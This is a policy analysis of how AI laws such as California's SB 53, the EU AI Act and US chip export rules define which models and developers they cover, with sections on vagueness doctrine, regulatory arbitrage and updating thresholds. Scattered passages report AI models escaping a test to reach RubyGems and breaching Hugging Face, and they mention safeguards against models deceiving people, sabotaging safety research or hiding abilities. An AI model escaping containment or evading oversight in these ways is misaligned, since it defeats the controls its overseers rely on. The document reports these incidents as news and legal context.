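OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

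*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the Midas Project had misread it. In the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown this ability in tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

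Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, found nothing ambiguous in the framework. The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

If California sued OpenAI, the state would first have to show that its reading of the company's framework was right. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they tend to read unclear penalty provisions in favour of the accused. It is hard to predict which approach a judge would take to a private document that a statute makes binding.

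If the safeguards do depend on autonomy, the state would then have to show how autonomous the model was. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, which is suggestive but not proof.

SB 53 also bans misleading statements about compliance, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI could rely on this exception if the state challenged its public defence of the release. The exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework.

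According to Nolan's report on the dispute, OpenAI did not argue that GPT-5.3-Codex was below 10^26 operations. Outsiders cannot tell whether it could have. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no ruling on the allegation.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, stressed that SB 53 demands little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it. If a company can avoid penalties by making an ambiguous promise instead of a precise one, lawyers will advise companies to write ambiguous frameworks.

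### Vagueness and fair notice in American courts

The US Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's liberty or property without due process of law. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a law violates this guarantee if people "must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the Supreme Court put it in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). The court struck down an Oklahoma statute that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality", because workers doing the same job earned different amounts and nobody could say where a locality ended. In later cases, the court gave a second reason for the doctrine, that vague laws let officials choose whom to punish.

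The sponsors' summary of the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence leaves gaps much like those in the Oklahoma statute. If the ban's prison sentences depended on the summary's definition, a vagueness challenge would be strong, because courts apply the vagueness doctrine most strictly to criminal laws.

US courts tolerate more vagueness in business rules with civil penalties than in criminal laws. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a licensing rule for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, reasoning that businesses can read the law in advance and ask officials what it means. An AI company with revenue above $500 million can afford to do both. A court is therefore unlikely to strike down SB 53 as a whole, particularly since its main coverage test is numerical.

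SB 53's term "catastrophic risk" is more open to challenge, because it covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a disaster. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause on crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime. The Court saw no general problem with judging how risky someone's actual conduct was. SB 53's test applies to an actual model, though the disaster is hypothetical, so the term would probably survive a challenge.

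Fair notice is a narrower defence that a company can use even if the law is valid. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the environmental agency's reading of its own disposal rule but cancelled the fine because the company could not have known of that reading beforehand. The Supreme Court ruled similarly in *FCC v. Fox* (2012), after the broadcasting regulator tightened its policy on swearing and applied it to programmes already shown. An American regulator can therefore adapt an open term to a new kind of model, but it may be unable to fine the first company it applies the new reading to. Developers have no notice of what the classified federal test contains, which would be a serious defect if the test carried penalties.

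### What *Loper Bright* changed

In *Loper Bright* (2024), a dispute over whether fishing companies had to pay for the federal observers on their boats, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference. It held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

Suppose Congress regulated "frontier models" without defining them, and an agency decided that the term covered every model above 10^24 operations. A judge would now look for the best reading of the statute and could conclude that a model far behind the leaders isn't a frontier model. The agency's expertise might still persuade the judge, but the judge wouldn't have to accept the agency's reading.

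Agencies keep considerable power even where Congress has not expressly authorized them to define a term. Courts still defer to agencies on facts, so an agency's estimate of a developer's training compute would be harder for the developer to contest than the agency's view of what counts as training.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) raise a further obstacle, the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, a US agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. They conclude that a licensing system for AI models would need new legislation. They consider the due process risks negligible, but advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

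*Loper Bright* has little direct effect on the state laws, because the Administrative Procedure Act governs federal agencies. In California, the attorney general must bring SB 53 cases in state court, which will interpret "material modifications" without a binding agency definition. Judges in New York and Illinois will probably consider that interpretation, since their legislatures copied the wording. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to matter well beyond the state.

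### Legal certainty in the EU

The nearest European equivalent is the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and their effects predictable, especially where they impose burdens or penalties. EU courts tolerate a fair amount of vagueness in rules applied to professionals. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), a consultancy that helped other companies run price-fixing cartels argued that it could not have foreseen a fine, because it didn't sell the products and the treaty's ban on cartels doesn't mention consultants. The Court of Justice upheld the fines, reasoning that the firm could have foreseen the result with appropriate legal advice.

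Much of EU competition law is loosely worded, yet the courts have allowed the Commission to impose very large fines under it. AI developers should expect similar treatment under the AI Act, whose definition of a general-purpose AI model includes the equally loose phrase "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, because legislators gave the Commission the power to enforce the Act but left its interpretation to judges. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, whose decision is final. Under Article 101 of the Act, the judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

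The guidelines do constrain the Commission, because EU courts have held that when it publishes rules for its own conduct, it can't depart from them in a particular case without good reason. If a company makes a narrow model and relies on the guidelines to treat it as outside the general-purpose AI category, a court might later disagree, and the company would have to comply from then on. But the Commission would struggle to fine the company for having relied on the guidelines, because it can fine providers only for intentional or negligent breaches, and following the Commission's own published view is hard to call negligent.

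A final answer can take many years. The Commission fined the chip maker Intel in 2009 for abusing its market position, and litigation over the fine lasted until 2024. The Commission could settle a case more quickly under Article 93 by making a provider's promises binding, but no court would then interpret the disputed term, and the next company would face the same uncertainty.

### What a number leaves open

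A numerical threshold removes most doubt about whether a law covers a model that is far above or below it. It tends to shift arguments about models near the threshold, and about what happens once a model is covered, to the meaning of other words.

| Question | Number | Words left to argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a frontier model in California? | 10^26 operations | "Material modifications" |
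| Is the developer "large"? | $500 million in revenue | Which companies are "affiliates" |
| Is the danger catastrophic? | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material", "single incident" |
| Is a model in the EU's upper tier? | 10^25 operations | Whether it "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks |
| Has a company that modifies a model become its provider in the EU? | One-third of the original compute | Whether its capabilities changed significantly |

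A developer might use 9 × 10^25 operations for a model's original training run, 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and 8 × 10^24 to generate private training data with another model. The first two add up to 9.4 × 10^25. Including the third brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, which exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model. The EU's guidelines expressly include operations used to generate such data in the upper-tier count. SB 53 lists the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but doesn't specify whether generating training data is part of any of these. The developer could reasonably leave those operations out, and would have a decent fair-notice defence if the state disagreed.

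This is still a much smaller problem than deciding whether a model is "highly capable". The disputed operations make up about 8 percent of the total, so they matter only to a developer already close to the threshold. The term "catastrophic risk" is a bigger problem, because every large frontier developer has to assess it, however far above the threshold its models are.

### Penalties and actions so far

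The Commission can fine a GPAI provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3 percent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. He gives a maximum of 1 percent for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same 3 percent for those breaches. His figure seems to come from Article 99, which covers false information given to other authorities. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which again raises the question of when the Act starts to apply.

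SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties under the law without a matching penalty. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of revenue. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a company that released a model without a promised safeguard and left it on sale for 60 days might have committed one violation or 60.

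New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set maximums ten times as high. The act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can have broken either law yet.

No fine under the AI Act's GPAI rules has been reported. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. This case looks simpler than the Hugging Face breach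 because a failure to report is easy to prove, but OpenAI could again argue that the Act doesn't cover testing.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

US authorities have mostly been able to act without deciding what a frontier model is. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June under its consumer protection statute, along with claims such as negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI says that suit is completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer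 protection law, has demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

In November California also sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the lack of safeguards for the hack. A court could decide whether OpenAI misled people without counting the operations used to train its models.

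### Does open wording help or hurt?

The Midas dispute suggests that a well-advised company may adopt whichever reading of a vague term suits it and wait to see whether anyone objects. Critics more often complain that open wording leads companies to do too much out of caution or too little by mistake. Small companies without specialist lawyers are more likely to be overcautious. If so, vague terms place the greatest burden on the companies that legislators usually want to spare, though there is little direct evidence on this yet.

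The argument for open wording is that companies can design models to stay under a numerical threshold. Bullock and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. They also describe a May 2024 version of SB 1047 that tried to prevent this. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough computing power that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. Legislators later replaced the performance test with a minimum cost, after objections that the bill would stifle innovation. The performance test would have let the state act against the developer of a very efficient model below the threshold, but the state would have needed experts to testify about what the developer should have expected.

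Open wording also lets a regulator deal with events that nobody foresaw, such as the escaped agents, which Scannell says the AI Act's drafters never envisaged. The Commission can try to apply the Act anyway because "placing on the market" is open to interpretation, whereas California's definition of a critical safety incident left no such room. This flexibility is an advantage for the EU, even if the courts eventually reject the Commission's reading.

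On the evidence so far, numerical thresholds work better for deciding which developers have duties, while open wording is easier to defend in the duties themselves. The EU's approach makes open wording less harsh because the AI Office can ask questions and order changes before it fines anyone. A rule that imposed a large penalty for breaching an unclear term, without those earlier steps, would be much harder to defend, and US courts might strike it down.

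Florida's consumer protection statute bans "unfair" and "deceptive" practices, terms at least as vague as "competently" or "systemic risk". Companies can work with them because courts have applied them to thousands of disputes over several decades. The new AI terms have no such history. If disputes over them take as long as the Intel case, the models in the first disputes will be long obsolete before the Court of Justice explains what the terms mean.

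## Regulatory arbitrage: avoiding a rule by staying outside its definition

A company that expects to lose an argument about what a term means can sometimes rearrange its business so that the term clearly doesn't apply. This is regulatory arbitrage if the company keeps doing much the same thing as before. It is normally legal, unlike smuggling chips or hiding training records. It works best against precise definitions, because a company can only be sure it falls outside a definition if it knows what the definition covers.

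A company's motive for staying outside a rule is hard to establish. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside California's SB 53, but its developer may have lacked the chips to use more. In the table, "documented" means that the public record shows both what companies did and which rule they were responding to. "Feared" means that the move would avoid the rule as written, but nobody seems to have shown that a company made it for that reason.

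| Move | Words that make it possible | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training just below a threshold | "Greater than" 10^25 or 10^26 operations | A slightly weaker model | Feared |
| Distilling or modifying a large model | Thresholds that count the new model's own training | Some lost ability | Distillation is common, but its use to avoid a rule is only feared |
| Putting the developer in a low-revenue company | Revenue counted "together with its affiliates" | Loss of control | Feared |
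| Keeping a model in-house | "Placing on the market", services "to the public" | Lost sales | Unreleased models exist, but avoidance is only feared |
| Withholding a model from the EU | "Placing on the market" in the EU | Lost European sales | Documented for data protection law, not for the AI Act |
| Renting chips abroad | Controls on exporting chips but not on renting them out | Rent, and dependence on a foreign operator | Documented |

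### Training less, or counting less

A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 6 percent to stay below SB 53's threshold of 10^26, and customers would hardly notice the difference. If it had no other frontier model, it would then avoid the law. But a run of 5 × 10^26 would have to shrink by four-fifths, and no company competing for the lead would give up that much compute to avoid publishing a safety framework. Only developers who would otherwise end up just above the threshold would therefore be tempted to cut their compute.

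Outsiders could hardly detect a developer cutting its training compute to stay below a threshold. Economists find tax avoidance by looking for firms that bunch just below a threshold, but public estimates of training compute are often off by a factor of two or more, so they would not reveal a cluster of models trained with between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. GPT-5's relatively small pre-training run is not evidence of avoidance, because chips were scarce and California had not yet enacted its threshold.

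A company may find it easier to lower its estimate of training compute than to change the training run. The European Commission accepts errors of up to 30 percent, so a company whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 operations could report 9 × 10^24 and stay out of the upper tier. The Commission would need the developer's records to tell whether the underestimate was deliberate.

Distillation lets a company reproduce much of a large model's ability with far less training. If a company that has never trained a large model distils somebody else's using 5 × 10^24 operations, SB 53 imposes no duties on it, however well the new model performs. A company that distils its own frontier model is already a frontier developer, so it avoids only the report on the new model. The EU's rules are harder to avoid this way, because a developer must count the compute that generated its private training data towards the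 upper tier, and the Commission can also designate a smaller general-purpose model into that tier.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. Saving money is a sufficient motive for the alleged copying, and DeepSeek had no American state threshold to avoid, because no state had enacted one yet.

Companies that adapt other developers' AI models can avoid becoming providers under EU rules by using less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Most use far less than that, so staying under the limit doesn't suggest that they are trying to avoid provider status.

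### Moving the developer below the revenue line

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The law includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a company can't avoid these duties by developing its models through a subsidiary with no sales.

A large company could instead finance an independent laboratory, supply it with chips and license its models, without holding enough shares or board seats to control it. The company would then have to trust the laboratory not to take its work to a competitor. That is a large risk to take to avoid duties that mostly consist of publishing and reporting, and the laboratory would still have the basic duties of a frontier developer. The arrangement might become more attractive under Illinois's law, which adds a yearly independent audit.

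There seems to be no public allegation that anyone has done this to avoid a frontier AI law. Technology companies' large minority stakes in AI laboratories predate these laws. Low revenue doesn't suggest avoidance either, since a laboratory may have little to sell yet. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company can also be exempt from the heavier duties for months without trying to be.

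### Keeping a model in-house

China's Interim Measures leave the most room for regulatory arbitrage because they exempt anyone who does not offer generative AI to the mainland public. The EU leaves less room, and Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model they never release is outside the AI Act. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company needs it to serve customers.

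A model that answers customers' emails would meet that test, and a company could hardly deny the connection if it used a model to write most of the code in its products. But a model that only helps researchers design the next model probably wouldn't meet the test. This gap matters more as AI does more research, because an in-house model can then be valuable without earning anything from outside customers.

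Under SB 53, training a frontier model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Large developers must also assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and send summaries of those assessments to the state. But a developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to somebody else.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that companies have unreleased models. They also release some models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, only to selected users. Concern about hacking explains these restrictions better than a wish to escape regulation does. The AI Act also has no exemption for models sold to only a few customers, so limiting sales is a poor way to avoid it.

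### Models withheld from the EU

The AI Act applies when a provider places a model on the EU market, so a company can avoid it by not releasing the model there. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has the best data on how often this happens and why. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK.

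GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, particularly for training on personal data, and models that handled images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text models. Nine others were mainly due to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays.

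The study ended too early to settle the matter. The Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026). For now, the results don't support blaming the Act, although *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists it among the laws that technology companies most often cite when products arrive late in Europe.

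GovAI also relied on public sources, which often include companies' own explanations, and these can be disputed. In June 2026, Apple said that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open up to rivals. Apple said the Commission's reading of the act would force it to give other assistants direct access to user data without essential protections. The Commission replied that the act did not prevent the launch and that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Apple described the same 18 months as a gradual rollout of its solution. Neither side mentioned a duty that depends on how capable a model is.

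Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, denies people and companies based in the EU rights to the multimodal models (those that process images as well as text). The AI Act's duties may still apply. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market but another company builds the model into a product there, that company can become the provider and take on the developer's duties, despite knowing much less about the model.

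Some delays affect only one way of accessing a model. Anthropic released the web app for Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, in the EU 71 days after the US, but European developers could build on the model from the first day. A similar delay today would not avoid the AI Act, because the model would already be on the EU market.

Delays have become rarer. GovAI found no publicly released model that the companies delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026. However, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency received Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model, three months after the first selected partners did. This delay does not show an attempt to avoid EU law. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

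Outsiders may have trouble tracking the next cases. In September the Commission would not say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

### Renting chips abroad

The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but for years Chinese companies could legally use the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an "export", and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai could therefore train a model on rented chips in Malaysia, with only instructions, data and results crossing the border.

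The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance and others were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres. According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), which relays the report, they leased capacity from foreign operators because US controls had made advanced chips hard to obtain in China. Renting was a way to stay outside those controls. In a separate case, American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, which would breach the rules.

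BIS first dealt with purchases, confirming on 31 May 2026 that a licence requirement dating from November 2023 covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. That coverage had become doubtful after the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era rule (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)). The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had but, as Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, did not define the phrase.

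A rule on renting chips took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS also called the chips "super intelligence" chips, following the president's September order on terminology, but the new name does not change what the rule covers.

The rule attaches a condition to the chips rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. The condition still applies after delivery, so an operator that first serves European customers and later switches to Chinese ones may need a licence too (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*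 (2026)).

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). Without a number, the word would have been very hard to apply. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

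At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would perform 10^23 operations in about four days, enough to reach the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model. They would need a little over a year to reach 10^25, the EU's upper tier, and more than ten years to reach 10^26, California's frontier threshold. A Chinese company could do useful work below the limit but could not train a leading model at a competitive pace. Because the rule limits speed and not total operations, it would allow a customer to reach any of these totals eventually, but a model that took ten years to train would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

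The limit also covers "linked data centers", which share work over a network and operate as one. Without this, a customer could have rented 700 chips from each of ten sites and combined them. The customer could still run separate experiments at ten unconnected sites, because the rule counts computing power by data centre or linked group. On the day the new definition took effect, Morrison Foerster was advising companies on how to organise around it. The firm suggested that operators with several sites consider whether the rule would add them together, and whether to separate their Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's.

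Two other terms could invite avoidance, though so far these are only possibilities. A company might move its headquarters out of China, but its ultimate parent would also have to be based elsewhere. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so an operator would have to know whether a customer was using the same chips to rank videos or to train a chatbot.

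The rule also makes it harder to get chips to the places where companies rented them. Sending advanced chips to Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand now requires a licence, unless the buyer is an American company. Washington may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026).

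Chinese companies reportedly tried to reserve computing capacity abroad shortly before the rule came out, though Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the Reuters story rests on three unnamed sources. Any such reservations gained the companies little time, because data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements contestable.

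The location gap was unusually easy to see because a large data centre is hard to hide and its operator knows who pays the bills. It still stayed open for four years after the US first restricted these chips in October 2022. A developer that cut a training run by 6 percent would leave much less evidence.

### One model under three laws

Suppose a Californian company called Cedar had $600 million in revenue last year. It trains a text model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and offers it to the public as a stand-alone chatbot in California, the EU and mainland China. (In practice, leading American developers don't offer their chatbots in mainland China.)

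**In the EU**, Cedar's model is general-purpose because it generates text and can perform a wide range of tasks. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the upper tier as a separate, later step. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that tier once its compute reaches a threshold, and Cedar's compute is twelve times that threshold. Cedar therefore has to notify the Commission, test the model and manage its systemic risks.

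**In California**, the model is a frontier model and Cedar is a large frontier developer. Cedar must publish a safety framework and a report on the model.

In China, the Interim Measures apply because Cedar offers generated text to the public. Cedar must control the chatbot's content and label any images and videos it generates. Cedar probably also needs a security assessment, because a popular chatbot could influence public opinion.

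Each row below changes one fact about Cedar and leaves the rest as they were.

| Changed fact | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training takes 9 × 10^25 operations | No change | No duties | No change |
| Training takes 9 × 10^24 operations | Lower tier | No duties | No change |
| Revenue was $400 million | No change in tier | Basic duties only | No change |
| Cedar uses the model only for its own research | Probably no duties | Framework, but no public report on the model | No duties |
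| Cedar leaves the EU market | No duties | No change | No change |
| Training takes place in Malaysia | No change | No change | No change |

Restricting the model to in-house use is the only change that affects Cedar's duties in all three places, but it would also end all the company's sales. The other changes help in one or two places at most, because the laws depend on different facts. Duties in the EU depend mainly on a model's abilities and whether it is on the market, those in California on the number of operations and revenue, and those in China on whether the public can use the service.

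Moving the training to Malaysia does not change how these three laws apply to Cedar. Such a move helped Chinese developers because US export controls depended on where the chips were. If Cedar had its headquarters in Beijing, the Malaysian data centre's suppliers would now need a US licence, because a training run of this size would take far more than 760 chips.

### Do large developers follow the strictest rule anyway?

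Some people doubt that regulatory arbitrage matters much, because a large developer will find it easier to meet the strictest standard everywhere than to maintain different models for different places. Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice and must also comply with SB 53, and a company that has tested a model for dangerous abilities can use the results for both. The absence of delays in early 2026, when the AI Act's duties already applied, is also consistent with this view.

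No jurisdiction has the strictest rules on every point. The EU has the lowest compute threshold for severe-risk duties, Illinois will require yearly audits, and China has the most demanding content rules. An American company is unlikely to apply China's requirement to uphold "Core Socialist Values" to its chatbot in the United States. Other duties apply in only one place, such as reporting an incident to the European Commission, which OpenAI reportedly failed to do in May. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025.

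GovAI's figures also show that companies do treat markets differently when a rule affects particular features or data. The argument fits duties that a developer can meet once per model, including most safety testing, much better than it fits rules about personal data or access for competitors.

For those model-level duties, the EU's lower threshold also gives developers less reason to stay below California's. A developer that cuts a training run from 1.05 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 operations but sells the model in Europe is still at almost ten times the EU's threshold. It still has to test the model and manage its risks, so it would avoid little more than some California paperwork. A developer that doesn't sell in Europe would avoid more, and is also less likely to have adopted the EU's standards voluntarily.

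## Ways to keep definitions current or to do without them

Companies can plan more easily around a definition that stays the same for years. Legislators can let someone update the definition as models change, or base duties on something else, such as the developer's size, a dangerous ability found in tests, or the harm itself. Each approach leads to new disputes about wording even as it settles some.

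### The Commission's power to move its threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, it "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act, a kind of secondary law, when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art". Under the amended procedure, set out on the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the act. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months.

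Scrutiny alone can therefore take six months. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median forecast, they will roughly double in that time.

The Commission has had this power since August 2024 but has not yet used it to change the threshold. In summer 2025 it planned to brief governments that September on an update, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

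One difficulty is deciding what the threshold is for. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend raising it to 10^26 so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the aim were to cover every model with a given level of ability, better algorithms would be a reason to lower it. Article 51(3) supports both aims, because it mentions both algorithmic improvements and the state of the art.

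Erben and colleagues compare three ways of updating the figure:

- A formula could set it at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Developers would find it harder to plan, and a leading laboratory could influence the threshold through what it disclosed.
- Officials could review the figure on fixed dates, but companies could time their training runs around the reviews.
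- An expert body could assess the figure continuously. It could react fastest, but it would need permanent staff, and developers would have less warning of changes.

The study leans towards continuous assessment, with reviews twice a year. That schedule fits poorly with Article 97, because a new review could begin before the previous change had taken effect.

### California's yearly recommendations

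SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department accepted public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The state's tracker, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August.

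The department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that earlier drafts let the attorney general change definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, so California's procedure is slower than the EU's even if everyone agrees.

The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that a definition covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These factors favour numerical thresholds over capability tests. A training compute threshold is simple, and developers can tell in advance whether they will meet it, but outsiders struggle to verify the result because developers increasingly keep their compute figures secret.

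The department must also consider whether "frontier model" still applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A review with this aim would bring the legal term closer to its ordinary meaning, but it is more likely to remove ageing models above 10^26 operations than to add a dangerous model below that threshold.

Congress could force a review by giving the rules an expiry date. In the Great American AI Act draft, the transparency and audit duties would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. But a deadlock in Congress could then end the duties even if nobody objected to the definition.

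### A definition maintained by federal testers

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Sexton also favours capability-based designations made in coordination with CAISI, because only the federal government can ensure a single standard across the states.

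The definition would be closer to what legislators care about than a count of operations, but CAISI would first need reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, objects that no agreed methods exist for measuring abilities in cyberattacks, weapons or self-improvement. Under that framework, CAISI would develop the methods later with the companies whose models it measures. The critique warns that Congress could displace state laws before the federal system could function.

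CAISI also has the right expertise but currently lacks money, authority and influence, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reports that it was only peripherally involved in the summer's decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The House draft would give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). However, CAISI's standards would be voluntary, so it would need a further power to write a binding definition.

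Congress would have to word that power carefully. Bullock and colleagues warn that an agency that can change only a compute figure might not be able to switch to a better measure. The final version of SB 1047 had this weakness, since a state agency could have reset the number of operations from 2027 but could not have replaced it with a different measure. If the power were very broad, however, courts might find that Congress had delegated too much.

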